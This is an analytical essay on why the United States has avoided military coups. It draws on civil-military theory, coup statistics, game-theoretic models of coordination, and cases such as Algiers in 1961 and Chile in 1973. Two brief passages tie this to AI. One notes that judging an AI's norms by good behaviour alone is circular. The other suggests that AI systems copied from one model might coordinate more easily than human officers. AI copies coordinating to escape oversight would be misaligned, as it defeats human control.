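In his book review *A Wake for Objective Control* (2026), Frank Hoffman returns to complaints that military views dominated the Pentagon during Donald Trump's first term, and asks whether officers had too much influence or had outmanoeuvred the civilians. It is hard to tell under objective control, because officers who win an argument about operations are acting as the theory prescribes. An article in Small Wars Journal (2025) calls the arrangement a deal with the devil, in which politicians grant the military autonomy and the military leaves them alone. This suggests that officers might feel released from the deal if civilians broke it.

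Feaver's evidence is more damaging to Huntington. The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* summarises Feaver's finding that, by many of Huntington's own measures, civilians did not adopt objective control during the Cold War. Huntington had also warned that the country would have to become more conservative to survive the Soviet threat, but it became more liberal in many respects and still prevailed. There was also no coup, so objective control cannot have been necessary to prevent one.

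But norms may explain restraint even if Huntington misdescribed how civilians and officers deal with each other. ACOUP's *Collections* (2025) argues that laws can restrain armed people only as far as those people collectively agree to obey them. Officers may also believe Huntington's theory even if it is false. Brooks quotes Major General William Rapp, a former commandant of the Army War College, who wrote that soldiers have learned Huntington's logic since they were junior lieutenants. A lieutenant who believes that professionals never meddle in politics may refuse to join a plot, even if his generals bargain with Congress.

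This is a fair defence of norms, but the book still fails to explain the years before 1957. Brooks adds that the same belief, that professionals are apolitical, can blind officers to their own political acts. An officer who is sure of it, and sure that he is a professional, has little reason to ask whether his actions are political.

### Evidence that would avoid the circle

Huntington defined a professional officer corps partly by its readiness to obey legitimate civilians. In a sympathetic account of his theory, the Washington Examiner's *Democracy at Arms* says that "a military that does not obey is not professional." By that definition, no professional army can stage a coup, because an army that does is no longer professional. *Agency Theory* suggests avoiding this circularity by treating obedience as part of a bargain, in which officers obey in exchange for autonomy. But then the bargain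 explains their obedience, and the theory becomes a version of Feaver's.

Arguments about norms are often circular even without the definition. If the only evidence that officers hold a norm is that they have obeyed, the norm cannot also explain the obedience. The officers in the second and fourth rows of the table above, one who fears punishment and one who would be ashamed to disobey, behave differently only when nobody is watching. Developers who train AI systems to hold norms have the same difficulty when they judge the training by good behaviour alone.

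Researchers need to measure the norm separately, preferably before a crisis. Surveys are the obvious method, and the results Brooks collects are somewhat worrying. In the late 1990s, 28 per cent of veterans who had served at high levels thought resigning in protest was a proper response to an unwise order. By 2013 the figure was 63 per cent, and 23 per cent thought an officer should resist such an order even at the risk of a court-martial. Heidi Urben surveyed more than 4,000 serving army officers and found that about a quarter thought it appropriate for them to criticise elected officials in public.

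These officers belonged to an army that had never attempted a coup, so the surveys can at least provide evidence against assuming that officers who obey believe they should. But the evidence is limited because the veterans were no longer subject to orders, people may give the answers their schools taught them, and someone who would resist an unwise order might still be appalled by a coup. It would be more useful to ask officers whether they would follow a trusted commander whom the president had just dismissed, and what they expect their colleagues to do.

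Surveying the same people before and after their training would also help. Blankshain (2020) notes in *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners* that if officers lean Republican, the service may have changed them, or Republicans may be more likely to join. Obedient people may likewise be more likely to choose military careers, in which case the schools deserve less credit for officers' obedience than they usually get.

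Comparing the services is another way to test whether officers obeyed only because they feared punishment. *Principled Agents* (2017) argues that the army, navy, air force and marines each interpret ambiguous policies according to their own culture. If they behave differently under the same president, the same laws and similar penalties, fear of punishment is unlikely to fully explain their obedience. Historians can also look for letters and diaries written before anyone knew how a crisis would end. The most persuasive would come from an officer who expected a challenge to the government to succeed, stood to gain from it, and refused to take part.

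## A large permanent army since 1940, from draftees to volunteers

When Truman dismissed MacArthur, the United States already had the kind of army Hamilton had warned against, a large one kept ready in peacetime for war with a strong enemy. It has kept one ever since, and in 1973 it stopped drafting citizens. The permanent army can be used to test whether geography explains the absence of coups, and the end of the draft to test whether reliance on citizen-soldiers does. Neither test isolates a single cause, because professional norms and divided control, which might also have prevented coups, were in place throughout.

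### The end of distance

The table gives rounded official figures for people on active duty.

| Year | Army | All services | Army, per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 190,000 | 334,000 | 145 |
| 1945 | 8.3 million | 12.1 million | 5,900 |
| 1953 | 1.5 million | 3.6 million | 960 |
| 1959 | 862,000 | 2.5 million | 485 |
| 1973 | 801,000 | 2.3 million | 380 |
| 2025 | about 450,000 | about 1.3 million | 130 |

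Military spending averaged 1 per cent of national output in the 1930s and 9 per cent between 1955 and 1964, according to *The Report of the President's Commission on an All-Volunteer Armed Force* (1970). President Richard Nixon had appointed the panel, known as the Gates Commission, to study the draft.

Relative to the population, today's army is about as small as it was in 1939. But it is far better armed and is no longer scattered among remote posts of one or two companies. The 82nd Airborne Division, which trains to leave for anywhere in the world within 18 hours, is based a day's drive from Washington.

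Of the three geographic restraints on the early army, only the lack of a dominant city remains. A thought experiment in The Conversation about an American coup suggests that plotters would have to secure Manhattan and large parts of Los Angeles as well as Washington. It also points out that the military's size and complexity might let senior conspirators move troops without anyone asking why.

### The garrison state that did not arrive

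In 1941 the political scientist Harold Lasswell forecast a "garrison state", in which lasting danger of war would bring soldiers, whom he called specialists on violence, to power in place of businessmen. He expected rulers to organise the whole of society for fighting because bombing had put civilians in danger along with soldiers. He considered this future probable, not certain, and made it depend on a long crisis. The Cold War was such a crisis and lasted more than forty years.

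In his farewell address in January 1961, President Eisenhower told Americans to guard against "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought" by the military-industrial complex, meaning the armed forces and the companies that supply them. He was worried about budgets and policy, not about a coup.

*In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (Friedberg, 2000) gives the fullest account of why Lasswell's forecast failed. Friedberg agrees that the country lost its safe isolation after the Second World War and that the threat of war created strong pressure for a more powerful central government. He then examines five things the government needed for the Cold War: money, manpower, weapons production, military research and supporting industries. In each case, he finds that the serious alternatives to the policies adopted would have demanded more of society and given the state more power. For instance,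 Truman repeatedly asked for compulsory military training for all young men, but Congress never put it into effect.

Friedberg's explanation combines institutions with beliefs. The separation of Congress from the president gave opponents of each scheme a place to block it. Americans' distrust of a strong state made any proposal that looked "statist" harder to defend, and some of the highest officials shared that distrust and restrained themselves. Friedberg admits that other opponents of federal power had worse motives. He says it was no coincidence that many southern Democrats who favoured states' rights were also racists.

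Stephen Krasner had suggested a simpler reason, that nuclear weapons let a weak government field a powerful force. Friedberg replies that nuclear weapons allowed more than one response, since some Americans wanted much larger programmes and the Soviet Union, which also had the bomb, built a far more intrusive state.

Many historians think the United States did become a garrison state. The Claremont Review of Books contrasts Friedberg with Michael Hogan, whose *A Cross of Iron* is an influential statement of that view, although Hogan too thought the outcome could have been much worse. Friedberg calls the view incomplete rather than wrong, because the American state grew a great deal but much less than many influential people thought necessary. The dispute is partly about what "garrison state" means. In the 1950s the United States came fairly close to being a state in which preparation for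 war shapes the economy, but it never came close to being ruled by soldiers, which is what Lasswell meant by the term.

Friedberg's evidence counts against Hamilton, who expected frightened people to give up their institutions for safety. The institutions survived and limited the effects of that fear. But Friedberg is explaining the size of the state. A modest, cheap army can still disobey, so his account doesn't explain why Cold War officers obeyed.

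### Do foreign enemies make an army safer?

In *Civilian Control of the Military*, Desch (1999) argues, contrary to Hamilton and Lasswell, that civilians control an army most easily when the main threats are foreign and least easily when they are domestic. A foreign enemy tends to bring experienced leaders to office, unite civilians behind them, and focus officers on threats abroad. A domestic threat divides civilians, who then compete for the army's support, and it turns officers' attention to affairs at home. Desch quotes Stanislaw Andreski, who had expressed part of the argument with the proverb "The devil finds work for idle hands".

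Desch judges civilian control by who gets their way when civilians and officers disagree. He classes the Cold War as a time of high foreign threat and the years after it as one of low threat. Earlier American periods fit his categories more loosely.

| Foreign threat | Domestic threat | Control Desch expects | American period | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Good | Cold War | Civilians usually prevailed, though MacArthur defied Truman |
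| Low | Low | Mixed | 1815 to 1860, and the 1990s | Jackson exceeded his orders in Florida; Powell obstructed Clinton |
| High | High | Poor | No clear case | |
| Low | High | Worst | 1861 to 1877 | President and Congress fought over the army, but its generals did not try to rule |

The theory fits these cases fairly well, and it fits Newburgh too, where the officers threatened Congress just as the British enemy was disappearing. It fits the bottom row less well. Civilians did divide and compete for the generals' support, as Desch would expect, but Grant and Sherman behaved better than MacArthur did under conditions the theory considers ideal. Desch himself says the theory cannot predict particular coups, and that the United States was in little danger of one even after civilian control weakened in the 1990s.

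In *The Guardianship Dilemma*, McMahon and Slantchev (2015) use a mathematical model to study Feaver's *problématique*, the problem that the guard may turn on the state it protects. They point out that the usual argument leaves out the aftermath of a coup, when the general who seized power inherits the government's enemies and must defeat them to enjoy that power.

In the model, a ruler gives a general resources, and the general either stays loyal or attempts a coup. Let *S* be the army's strength, meaning its resources multiplied by the general's competence. The ruler's own guard has a strength of 1, and the outside threat has a strength of *T*. A coup succeeds with probability *S*/(*S* + 1), and the army beats the outside threat with probability *S*/(*S* + *T*). Ruling is worth 1 to the general, serving loyally is worth *b*, and attempting a coup costs him *c*. He stays loyal when

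*b* × *S*/(*S* + *T*) ≥ *S*/(*S* + 1) × *S*/(*S* + *T*) − *c*

This example assumes an army of strength 4 and uses McMahon and Slantchev's illustrative values, *b* = 0.25 and *c* = 0.30.

| Outside threat | Chance of defeating it | Value of loyalty | Value of a coup | General's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.20 | 0.34 | Coup |
| 4 | 50% | 0.125 | 0.10 | Loyalty |

The larger threat makes both choices worse for the general, but it hurts him more if he stages a coup, because he then has more to lose by being defeated and has already spent resources on the coup. This much is consistent with Desch's argument, but McMahon and Slantchev add that a ruler who knows the size of the threat can always prevent a coup by adjusting what she gives the army, though she may have to leave it too weak for its job. Coups happen in the model only when the general knows more about the threat than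 the ruler does. If she believes the threat is large and pays for a strong army, but the general can see that it is small, he has the means to seize power and little to fear afterwards.

By this reasoning, the late 1950s would have been dangerous if the military had known more about Soviet missiles than civilian leaders did. Many American politicians believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles when it was actually behind, and they wanted to spend accordingly. Air force generals made the same mistake. Eisenhower, who had photographs from spy planes and long experience of generals asking for money, doubted that the Soviets were ahead. He was better informed than much of his military.

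More basically, the model may not apply to the United States because it assumes that every general would take power if it were easy enough (formally, *b* + *c* < 1). If officers find taking power shameful, or can expect a comfortable retirement and perhaps an election campaign, *b* + *c* may be above 1, and they would then stay loyal whatever the threat. Believers in professional norms deny the assumption, but McMahon and Slantchev adopt it to make the problem interesting. They also mention that very large and complex armies may be harder to organise for a coup, which could help explain why the Soviet and Chinese armies did not seize power, though they expect such cases to be rare.

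Desch's account fits the American record best. Studies have also found that coups are rarer during wars and international crises, which supports Desch over Lasswell, although an army at the front may have fewer chances to plot. Hamilton was wrong to expect that citizens who relied on soldiers would come to accept them as masters, but he was closer to the truth in expecting danger to strengthen the executive at the legislature's expense. Congress has not declared war since 1942, yet presidents have since sent troops into large wars in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq. A foreign enemy may therefore reduce the risk that a general will seize power as Caesar did, while making it easier for a president to rule as the Stuarts did.

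### What draftees were supposed to prevent

Congress introduced the first peacetime draft in 1940, let it lapse in 1947 and restored it a year later. Senator Arthur Vandenberg opposed the 1940 draft as repugnant to republican institutions and said that it led "in dark directions". By 1970, critics of a volunteer army were making the opposite argument, that draftees helped protect the republic.

The citizen-soldier explanation relies on at least three mechanisms. One is that soldiers with families and friends in civilian life may refuse to fire on people like themselves, which would obstruct a lawless president as well as a general. Paine's *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* makes a related point about dictatorships, where an army can betray a ruler by refusing to put down an uprising as well as by staging a coup.

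Turnover offers a different kind of protection, because a commander who wants soldiers to follow him against the government needs time to win their loyalty, and men who leave after two years may not serve long enough to develop it. Turnover does not restrain a president, whose authority does not depend on knowing the troops.

Draftees' families also vote, so if the government can send anyone's son to fight, more voters have a reason to watch what it does with the army. Their scrutiny works slowly and would not stop a coup that is over in a weekend, but it may discourage a president from building up or misusing an army over several years.

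The evidence on whether soldiers will refuse to fire on their own people is mixed. *Military Conscription and Nonviolent Resistance* combines a survey experiment with a comparison of countries and finds that conscription makes opponents of a regime expect less repression, which makes mass protest more likely. But this is largely evidence about what protesters expect rather than what soldiers do. In May 1970, members of the Ohio National Guard, part-time soldiers often close in age to the students they faced, fired at a protest at Kent State University and killed four people. And most of the soldiers who besieged Congress in 1783 had been civilians a few months earlier.

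### The Gates Commission's answer

The Gates Commission, whose members included the economists Milton Friedman and Alan Greenspan, reported in February 1970. According to the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office, its true task was to work out how to end the draft, as Nixon had promised in his 1968 campaign.

The commission took seriously the objection that draftees prevent a separate military outlook that could threaten civilian authority. It replied partly that, in a force of 2.5 million, only about one enlisted man in six would have been drafted or have volunteered to avoid the draft. A mixed force of draftees and volunteers would need 440,000 recruits a year and a volunteer force 325,000, so turnover would fall by about a quarter. The commission expected about 65 per cent of the volunteers to leave after a single tour.

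It also argued that officers, who were already volunteers, set the tone of an army. In other countries, military interventions in politics usually began with officers and happened where civilian leadership was weak or people questioned its legitimacy, whether or not the army had conscripts. Civilian control had to come from Congress, the White House and the military hierarchy, not from the lowest ranks.

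The commission's arithmetic on turnover is persuasive. The services also move commanders to new posts every few years, which separates generals from their troops whether those troops are volunteers or draftees. The commission's historical argument is weaker. It observed that volunteer forces had never threatened civilian control in the United States, but those forces had been tiny in peacetime.

The commission found little evidence that the views of enlisted men affect their officers' thinking, which may well be true. But in its argument about officers, the commission didn't consider that conscripts might matter in another way. They can foil a general's plot by disobeying orders, even if they don't change his mind.

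The commission argued instead that ending the draft would give voters more say over war. A president could call up more men on his own authority under the draft, but once it ended he would have to ask Congress to restart it, and the country would debate the war. This strengthens Congress only if the war needs more soldiers than volunteers can supply. The legal authority for the draft expired in June 1973, according to FPRI's *From Black Boots to Desert Boots* (2014). The United States later fought in Afghanistan for twenty years without reinstating it. Voters' anger at the Vietnam draft had helped end the draft, which also removed much of their personal stake in later wars.

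### Algiers, April 1961

The best documented case of conscripts obstructing a coup comes from France. In early April 1961 President Charles de Gaulle announced that he would negotiate with the Algerian nationalists, whom the French army had been fighting for nearly seven years. About 500,000 French soldiers were in Algeria and very few were at home. The historian Brazzoduro reports in *Le transistor pendant la guerre d'Algérie* that France sent about two million soldiers over the whole war, 1.2 million of them conscripts.

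Some officers saw trouble coming. In his memoir, *Les transmissions de la gendarmerie durant le putsch des généraux*, Mouillé (2023), a captain of the military police, recalls receiving a strange leaflet the previous winter from the Secret Armed Organisation, a group he had never heard of that wanted to keep Algeria French.

On the night of 21 April four generals used a single paratroop regiment to seize Algiers. They arrested loyal commanders and took over the radio stations. General Maurice Challe urged the army in a broadcast to honour its oath to keep Algeria, so that its dead would not have "died for nothing" (translated by Grau, 2016, *From Counter-Insurgents to Right Wing Terrorists*). The generals also promised the conscripts a shorter term of service.

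De Gaulle replied on Sunday 23 April, in uniform. He announced that he was assuming full powers and forbade every French citizen, and soldiers above all, to carry out the rebels' orders. The generals controlled the radio stations in Algiers, but Radio Monte-Carlo repeated the speech every hour and its signal reached Algeria. Many conscripts could hear it because they owned battery-powered transistor radios, which had gone on sale in France five years earlier.

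In the Global Nonviolent Action Database's account, most loyal conscripts stayed in their barracks and ignored the generals' orders. Other soldiers lost documents on purpose or slowed messages and transport, and some units set up committees to run themselves. Pilots flew more than half of the transport and fighter aircraft out of Algeria so that the rebels could not use them to invade France. On Monday, ten million workers in France stopped work for an hour. The police in Algiers returned to the government's side on Tuesday, and that night the generals abandoned the city.

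Louis Terrenoire, de Gaulle's information minister, called the coup's defeat a "victory of transistors". Brazzoduro thinks this is an exaggeration. It certainly also helped that many senior officers waited to see who would win, and that the rebels would have had to cross the Mediterranean to take Paris. The database credits nonviolent resistance with most of the result, but its purpose is to document such resistance.

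Still, the case is good evidence that conscripts can stop a coup. They withheld the work that half a million men do to keep an army running, and did not have to refuse an order to shoot at a French crowd, as the usual story suggests. Their motive was plain, since the generals wanted to continue a war that kept the conscripts from going home. Reluctance to kill other Frenchmen also protected the plotters. On Tuesday de Gaulle called on loyal troops to fire on the rebels, and none did.

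Conscripts had not stopped the revolt of May 1958, although large numbers of them had been serving in Algeria since 1956. Officers there joined the revolt, which threatened to spread to mainland France, brought down the government and returned de Gaulle to power. The difference in 1961 was that de Gaulle, who had far more authority than the ministers of 1958, told the conscripts directly what to refuse, and they could hear him. Conscription alone is therefore not enough. Soldiers also need to know that the order is unlawful and have some reason to think others will refuse it.

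### Fifty years of volunteers

The United States ended the draft in 1973 and has had no coup attempt since, so draftees cannot have been necessary to prevent one. They may still have reduced an already very small risk, but half a century is too short to detect such an effect.

The volunteer force is also closer to an army of citizen-soldiers than the word "professional" implies. Many volunteers serve for a few years and go home, as the Gates Commission expected, and members of the large reserve forces keep civilian jobs. An army of isolated lifelong soldiers, like the Foreign Legion and parts of the French paratroops, would be a harder test of the explanation.

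How isolated American soldiers have become depends on what one measures. Rostker (2006), in *The Evolution of the All-Volunteer Force*, finds the force broadly representative of the American people. War on the Rocks (2020) calls the divide between soldiers and civilians large and growing, but argues that a draft would not repair it. Desch reports that some scholars claim soldiers' and civilians' political and social attitudes have drifted apart since 1973. These judgments are compatible, because recruits can come from every part of the country and still develop their own outlook once they serve, and few families have a member in a small force, however representative it is. About 0.4 per cent of Americans are on active duty now, compared with nearly 9 per cent in 1945. Roughly three-quarters of the members of Congress in the early 1970s had served in the military, and fewer than a fifth have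 today.

The mechanism that depends on voters is probably the one this distance weakens most. The effect on whether soldiers would refuse an unlawful order is much less certain, because a recruit from Ohio still has parents in Ohio, and nobody has tested his loyalty to them against his loyalty to his unit.

The closest American parallel to Algiers came in 2021, when President Joe Biden ended the war in Afghanistan. Senior generals later told the Senate that they had favoured keeping about 2,500 troops there, but they carried out the withdrawal. Many veterans felt that the government had thrown away their sacrifices, a charge much like the one Challe had made to his soldiers. A Marine lieutenant colonel who attacked his superiors in an online video lost his command within a day and later pleaded guilty at a court-martial. The generals' position was easier than that of the French officers,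 since Afghanistan was not American territory and they did not have to abandon a million settlers. The episode is evidence of the officers' restraint, but because no general asked the troops to resist, it leaves open what volunteers would do under less restrained officers.

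## What coups in other countries since 1950 show about the United States

American generals have lobbied, stalled and sometimes defied orders since 1950, but none has asked his troops to overthrow the government, so nobody knows how the troops would respond. Officers in other countries have attempted hundreds of coups. Those attempts give some idea of which countries are at risk, and why some plots collapse within hours while others succeed with almost no shooting.

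### How unusual the American record is

Powell and Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. African countries had 169, countries in the Americas had 145, and Europe had 12. Attempts peaked in the mid-1960s and then became rarer. The total since 1950 had passed 490 by July 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026).

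Africa accounts for most of the recent increase. *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026) reports eleven coups there between 2020 and 2025. On 29 August 2026, soldiers in Niger fought troops loyal to the general who had seized power three years earlier. Powell and Thyne have provisionally added this to their list of coup attempts.

This amounts to about four attempts for every hundred years of a country's existence. A country that ran this average risk from 1950 to 2025 would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of avoiding an attempt. But few countries run the average risk. Attempts took place in 94 states up to 2010, so the United States is among the roughly half of the world's states that had none.

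### Poverty and the coup trap

In *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power*, Londregan and Poole (1990) used data on 121 countries from 1950 to 1982 to estimate jointly how poverty affects coups and how coups affect poverty. Poorer countries were much more likely to have a coup. A country that had already had one was also more likely to have another than an equally poor country that had not, an effect known as the "coup trap". Londregan and Poole found little sign that coups slowed the growth of incomes.

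Each doubling of income per person cut the probability of a successful coup by between 40 and 70 per cent, depending on the region, according to The Globalist, which cites a "classic study" that is probably theirs.

Later research has confirmed the coup trap more firmly than the effect of income. *When to Expect a Coup D'État?* (Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt, 2016) tested 66 proposed causes on monthly data for 164 countries from 1952 to 2011. It used more than three million versions of a statistical model, each with a different combination of causes, to see which results held up. It singled out slow economic growth, previous coups and other political violence, but not low income. *Citizens, Autocrats, and Plotters* (Galetovic and Sanhueza, 2000), which covered only autocracies, found that a recession raised the chance of a coup attempt in the following year by 47 per cent on average, while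 the level of income had a weak effect. Wealth might still protect a country by helping it to stay democratic, which a study of autocracies would miss.

Niger's recent history suggests one way the trap works. General Abdourahamane Tchiani overthrew an elected president in 2023 and justified it by the government's failure against jihadist insurgents, but the insurgency then grew worse. In allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), the political scientist Salah Ben Hammou argues that frontline soldiers suffer the losses in such a war but have little say in how their rulers fight it, and that their frustration turns into plots. These soldiers could also use Tchiani's justification for his own coup against him.

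### How much is left for American causes

American income per person has been roughly four times the world average since 1950, which is two doublings. The table applies The Globalist's range to the average risk, but this is only a rough guide because the range is for successful coups and the table covers attempts.

| | Chance of an attempt each year | Chance of none from 1950 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
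| Average country | 4% | 4% |
| Four times as rich, if each doubling cuts the risk by 40% | 1.4% | 33% |
| Four times as rich, if each doubling cuts the risk by 70% | 0.4% | 76% |

So wealth alone could make the absence of an American coup since 1950 unsurprising, and the United States also had an old democracy and no previous coups. In *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2014), Svolik used data on democratic breakdowns to look for an age at which a democracy's risk of breakdown drops sharply and stays low. He found such a drop for military coups but not for takeovers by leaders already in office. The age of American democracy therefore helps explain why no general has seized power, but it gives no similar reason to expect that a president won't.

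After these deductions, very little remains for the two-year funding rule or West Point to explain in the period since 1950. They may still have helped the democracy survive long enough to become old, but a coup-free record in a rich, long-established democracy is poor evidence that either one prevented coups. *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup*, a student project published by LSE, found that the military's influence in government predicted coups far better than anything else. But the military's low influence in American government is a large part of what has to be explained.

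The deductions work badly for earlier periods. By the economist Angus Maddison's estimates, the United States in 1910 was only about as rich as Chile was in 1973, when Chile's army seized power. In 1783 it was much poorer, its institutions were new, and it had no long record of military obedience. Mexico and Argentina began in a similar position and fell into the coup trap within a few years. Specifically American causes therefore matter most at the beginning, when they prevented a first coup. Washington's conduct at Newburgh and Grant's in 1868 may have done more to keep the country free of coups than anything a modern general has done. *Coup d'Etat in the United States* (Ho 1996), a naval officer's master's thesis, credits the record more to luck than to planning, and for those early years this is hard to refute.

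### Why officers watch one another

For *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh compiled a list of 471 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000 to compare success rates. He also spent 300 hours interviewing people who had taken part in coups, mainly in Ghana, to reconstruct what officers had known and expected hour by hour.

Singh found that most officers in a coup cared more about avoiding a fight inside the army than about which side they preferred, and so tried to end up on the same side as everyone else. He rejects the common ideas that officers in effect vote for the side they prefer and that the side with more firepower wins, as in a battle. In April 1967 a Ghanaian lieutenant with about 120 men briefly took control of key points in the capital, although the rest of the army could easily have crushed him.

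This makes a coup a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what that person expects the others to do. Suppose the commanders of two units near a capital have to decide whether to join a plot, and neither can find out what the other will do. The numbers are invented.

| | Second unit joins | Second unit stays loyal |
|---|---|---|
| First unit joins | Each gains 2 | Each loses 5 |
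| First unit stays loyal | Each loses 5 | Each gains 3 |

Let *p* be the first commander's estimate of the chance that the second will join. Joining is worth 2*p* − 5(1 − *p*) to him on average, or 7*p* − 5. Staying loyal is worth 3(1 − *p*) − 5*p*, or 3 − 8*p*. He does better by joining when

7*p* − 5 > 3 − 8*p*, which means *p* > 8/15, or about 53 per cent.

Both commanders would be better off if they stayed loyal, but each will join a coup if he thinks the other is somewhat more likely than not to join. A coup can therefore succeed even though neither commander wanted it.

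Suppose each commander thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the other will join the coup. Staying loyal is worth 0.6 and joining −2.9, so both stay loyal. Then the plotters announce on national radio that the army has taken power and the president has fled. If this raises each estimate to 70 per cent, staying loyal is worth −2.6 and joining −0.1. Both join, which makes the announcement true, although the broadcast itself gave the plotters no extra soldiers and made them no more popular.

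A private telephone call would be less effective, even if the commander believed it, because he would not know whether the other commander had received the same call. When the news is broadcast, each commander hears it and knows that the other has heard it too. Singh calls the plotters' task "making a fact" and argues that this is why they try to seize the radio station so early.

A government can also use broadcasts against a coup, as Charles de Gaulle did against the generals in Algiers in 1961. In Moscow in August 1991, the plotters controlled state television but let the evening news show Boris Yeltsin defying them from the top of a tank. In Turkey in 2016, soldiers forced a state television presenter to read out their statement, but the president then appeared on another channel by video call and brought large crowds into the streets. The Conversation counts his appearance among the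 main reasons that coup failed. Soldiers who mutinied in Niger in 2026 tried to take the presidential palace and the national television station, according to allAfrica's *Des dizaines d'arrestations parmi les soldats mutinés, retour au calme à Niamey* (2026). They failed, and other units had no announcement to respond to, because the mutineers never made a public statement, according to New Vision's *Niger mutiny suppressed, but questions remain over junta's cohesion* (2026).

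A broadcast announcing a coup fails if someone visibly goes on fighting. Soldiers in Benin announced in December 2025 that they had taken over, but the presidential guard and neighbouring countries intervened, and the plotters were arrested (DW, *How Africa can halt the 'new wave' of coups*, 2025).

Singh's figures on rank support his account. Attempts led by the most senior officers succeeded about two-thirds of the time, much more often than attempts led from the middle or bottom of the army. A chief of staff can call the other commanders to a meeting and tell them what the army has decided, but a captain has to seize a building before he can do the same. Senior officers also command more troops, however, so their success is consistent with the view that coups are decided like battles. Stronger evidence for Singh's account comes from cases in which small forces won, or nearly won, because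 larger ones waited to see what would happen.

Singh mainly explains why coup attempts succeed or fail once begun, and the United States has not had one. His account still bears on American restraint, because officers who expect an attempt to fail are unlikely to begin it. According to The Conversation, he argues that the plotters in the recent African wave drew more on their own countries' long histories of military intervention than on events in neighboring countries. This may be part of the coup trap, because where the army has seized power before, a commander who hears a coup announced has reason to think that others will go along with it.

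In the United States, a commander has reason to think that others will stay loyal. Saideman holds that officers in old democracies never consider a coup, but in the example even an ambitious general would stay loyal if he thought everyone else would. The norm can also change what officers want. If joining a successful coup shamed each commander so badly that it was worth −4 to him instead of 2, he would have to be 89 per cent sure that the other would join before he did. At −5 or below, he would not join however sure he was.

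Shame is the more durable of these two effects, because it would still restrain an officer who believed the coup would succeed. The expectation that others will stay loyal could disappear in one evening, and it takes no effort to maintain only because no one has tested it. The example also assumes that commanders cannot know what the others are thinking, which may not be true of AI systems that are copies of one model.

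### Keeping several armed forces

Many rulers distrust their armies and set up other forces to oppose them, a practice called counterbalancing. James Quinlivan described it in *Coup-Proofing* (1999), a study of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. Each government kept a second army, recruited from groups with family, tribal or religious ties to the ruler, and several security agencies that watched the soldiers and one another. To keep plotters from expecting a quick and bloodless success, the second army only had to be near the capital and certain to fight, even if it could not defeat the regular army.

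In the example, one unit now has its own reasons to stay loyal whatever the other does. The other unit's commander knows this, so he thinks it less likely that everyone will join the coup.

In *Preventing Coups d'État* (2018), Erica De Bruin used new data on security forces in 110 countries to test counterbalancing, the practice of keeping armed forces outside the regular military's chain of command. Coup attempts were more likely to fail against rulers who did this. But counterbalancing did not reliably discourage officers from trying, and an attempt became more likely in the year after a ruler created a new force. Officers resent a rival that takes their money and recruits, and they have a reason to strike before it is ready. In Ghana, President Kwame Nkrumah built up a well-equipped guard regiment that the army hated. In February 1966 the army overthrew him while he was abroad, and the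 guard surrendered after resisting for some hours.

A guard can also carry out the coup itself. Tchiani had commanded Niger's presidential guard before he overthrew the president it was supposed to protect. In Madagascar, the elite unit that helped bring Andry Rajoelina to power in 2009 turned against him in October 2025 (Deccan Chronicle, *Madagascar Military Power Grab Highlights Africa's Coup Problem Beyond the Sahel*). But Benin's guard saved the country's president two months later, so the outcome depends heavily on who commands the guard and what he wants.

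The United States has several armed forces, but nobody designed them to fight one another. The army, navy, air force and marines compete for money and prestige, and any of them might refuse to follow another's general. But they all answer to the same president and secretary of defence and serve under joint commanders in operations, so they are a weaker counterweight than the forces De Bruin studied. Saideman notes that the army's bases are scattered rather than concentrated around Washington, but he attributes this largely to politicians competing for bases.

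The National Guard is closer to a true counterweight. It has more than 400,000 members, and a state's Guard obeys its governor unless the president calls it into federal service. The Conversation lists this arrangement among the main obstacles to an American coup, since no single officer commands all the troops in the country. A general who seized Washington would still face fifty governors, who could address the public on television and many of whom have combat units.

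The Guard also largely avoids the danger that De Bruin found, because state forces are older than the regular army and no president created them as a new rival to it. But the Guard trains with the army and uses much of its equipment, and its officers may think about a crisis in much the same way. It also protects much better against a general than against a president, who can take command of it by a lawful order. In September 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's Guard to keep Black students out of a school in Little Rock, and withdrew it only after a federal court ruled against him. Four days later, after a mob had gathered at the school, Eisenhower put the state's whole Guard under federal command.

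### Chile, 1973

Chile is the most troubling comparison for anyone who trusts professional norms to prevent coups. Before the 1973 coup, it had versions of most of the restraints that Americans credit with preventing a coup at home. It had been under constitutional government since 1932, its officers had trained on the Prussian model since the nineteenth century, its elected congress had power over the budget, and conscripts served in the army's ranks.

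In 1970 the Chilean army's commander, General René Schneider, declared that the army would accept whichever president was chosen under the constitution. In September Salvador Allende, a Marxist, came first in the election with just over 36 per cent of the vote, which left the final choice to congress. Officers and former officers who wanted to stop Allende concluded that they had to remove Schneider first. On 22 October a group linked to a retired general, Roberto Viaux, tried to kidnap Schneider. He drew his pistol, and they shot him. He died three days later. The CIA had been encouraging a coup on President Richard Nixon's orders. A US Senate committee reported in 1975 that the agency had passed submachine guns to a second group of plotters hours before the shooting.

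The killing had the opposite of its intended effect. It shocked the officers into closing ranks, and the norm survived even though Schneider was the person most closely associated with it. Congress confirmed Allende, and General Carlos Prats, who shared Schneider's view, took over the army.

It broke down over the next three years, as the army was drawn into a quarrel between civilians. In November 1972 Allende made Prats interior minister to help end a truckers' strike that had paralysed the country. The appointment calmed the strike but made Prats look like a supporter of the government. It also clearly went against Huntington's advice to keep officers out of politics.

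On 29 June 1973 a tank regiment attacked the presidential palace. Prats went into the street with a submachine gun and persuaded crews to surrender, and no other regiment joined the attack. In August, officers' wives demonstrated outside his house. He asked his generals for a declaration of support, and most refused. On 22 August the Chamber of Deputies voted by 81 to 47 to accuse Allende of breaking the constitution, and called on the officers in his cabinet to stop it. Prats resigned the next day because he did not want to split the army. Two generals who commanded important troops in Santiago resigned with him. His successor was Augusto Pinochet, whom both Prats and Allende believed to be loyal.

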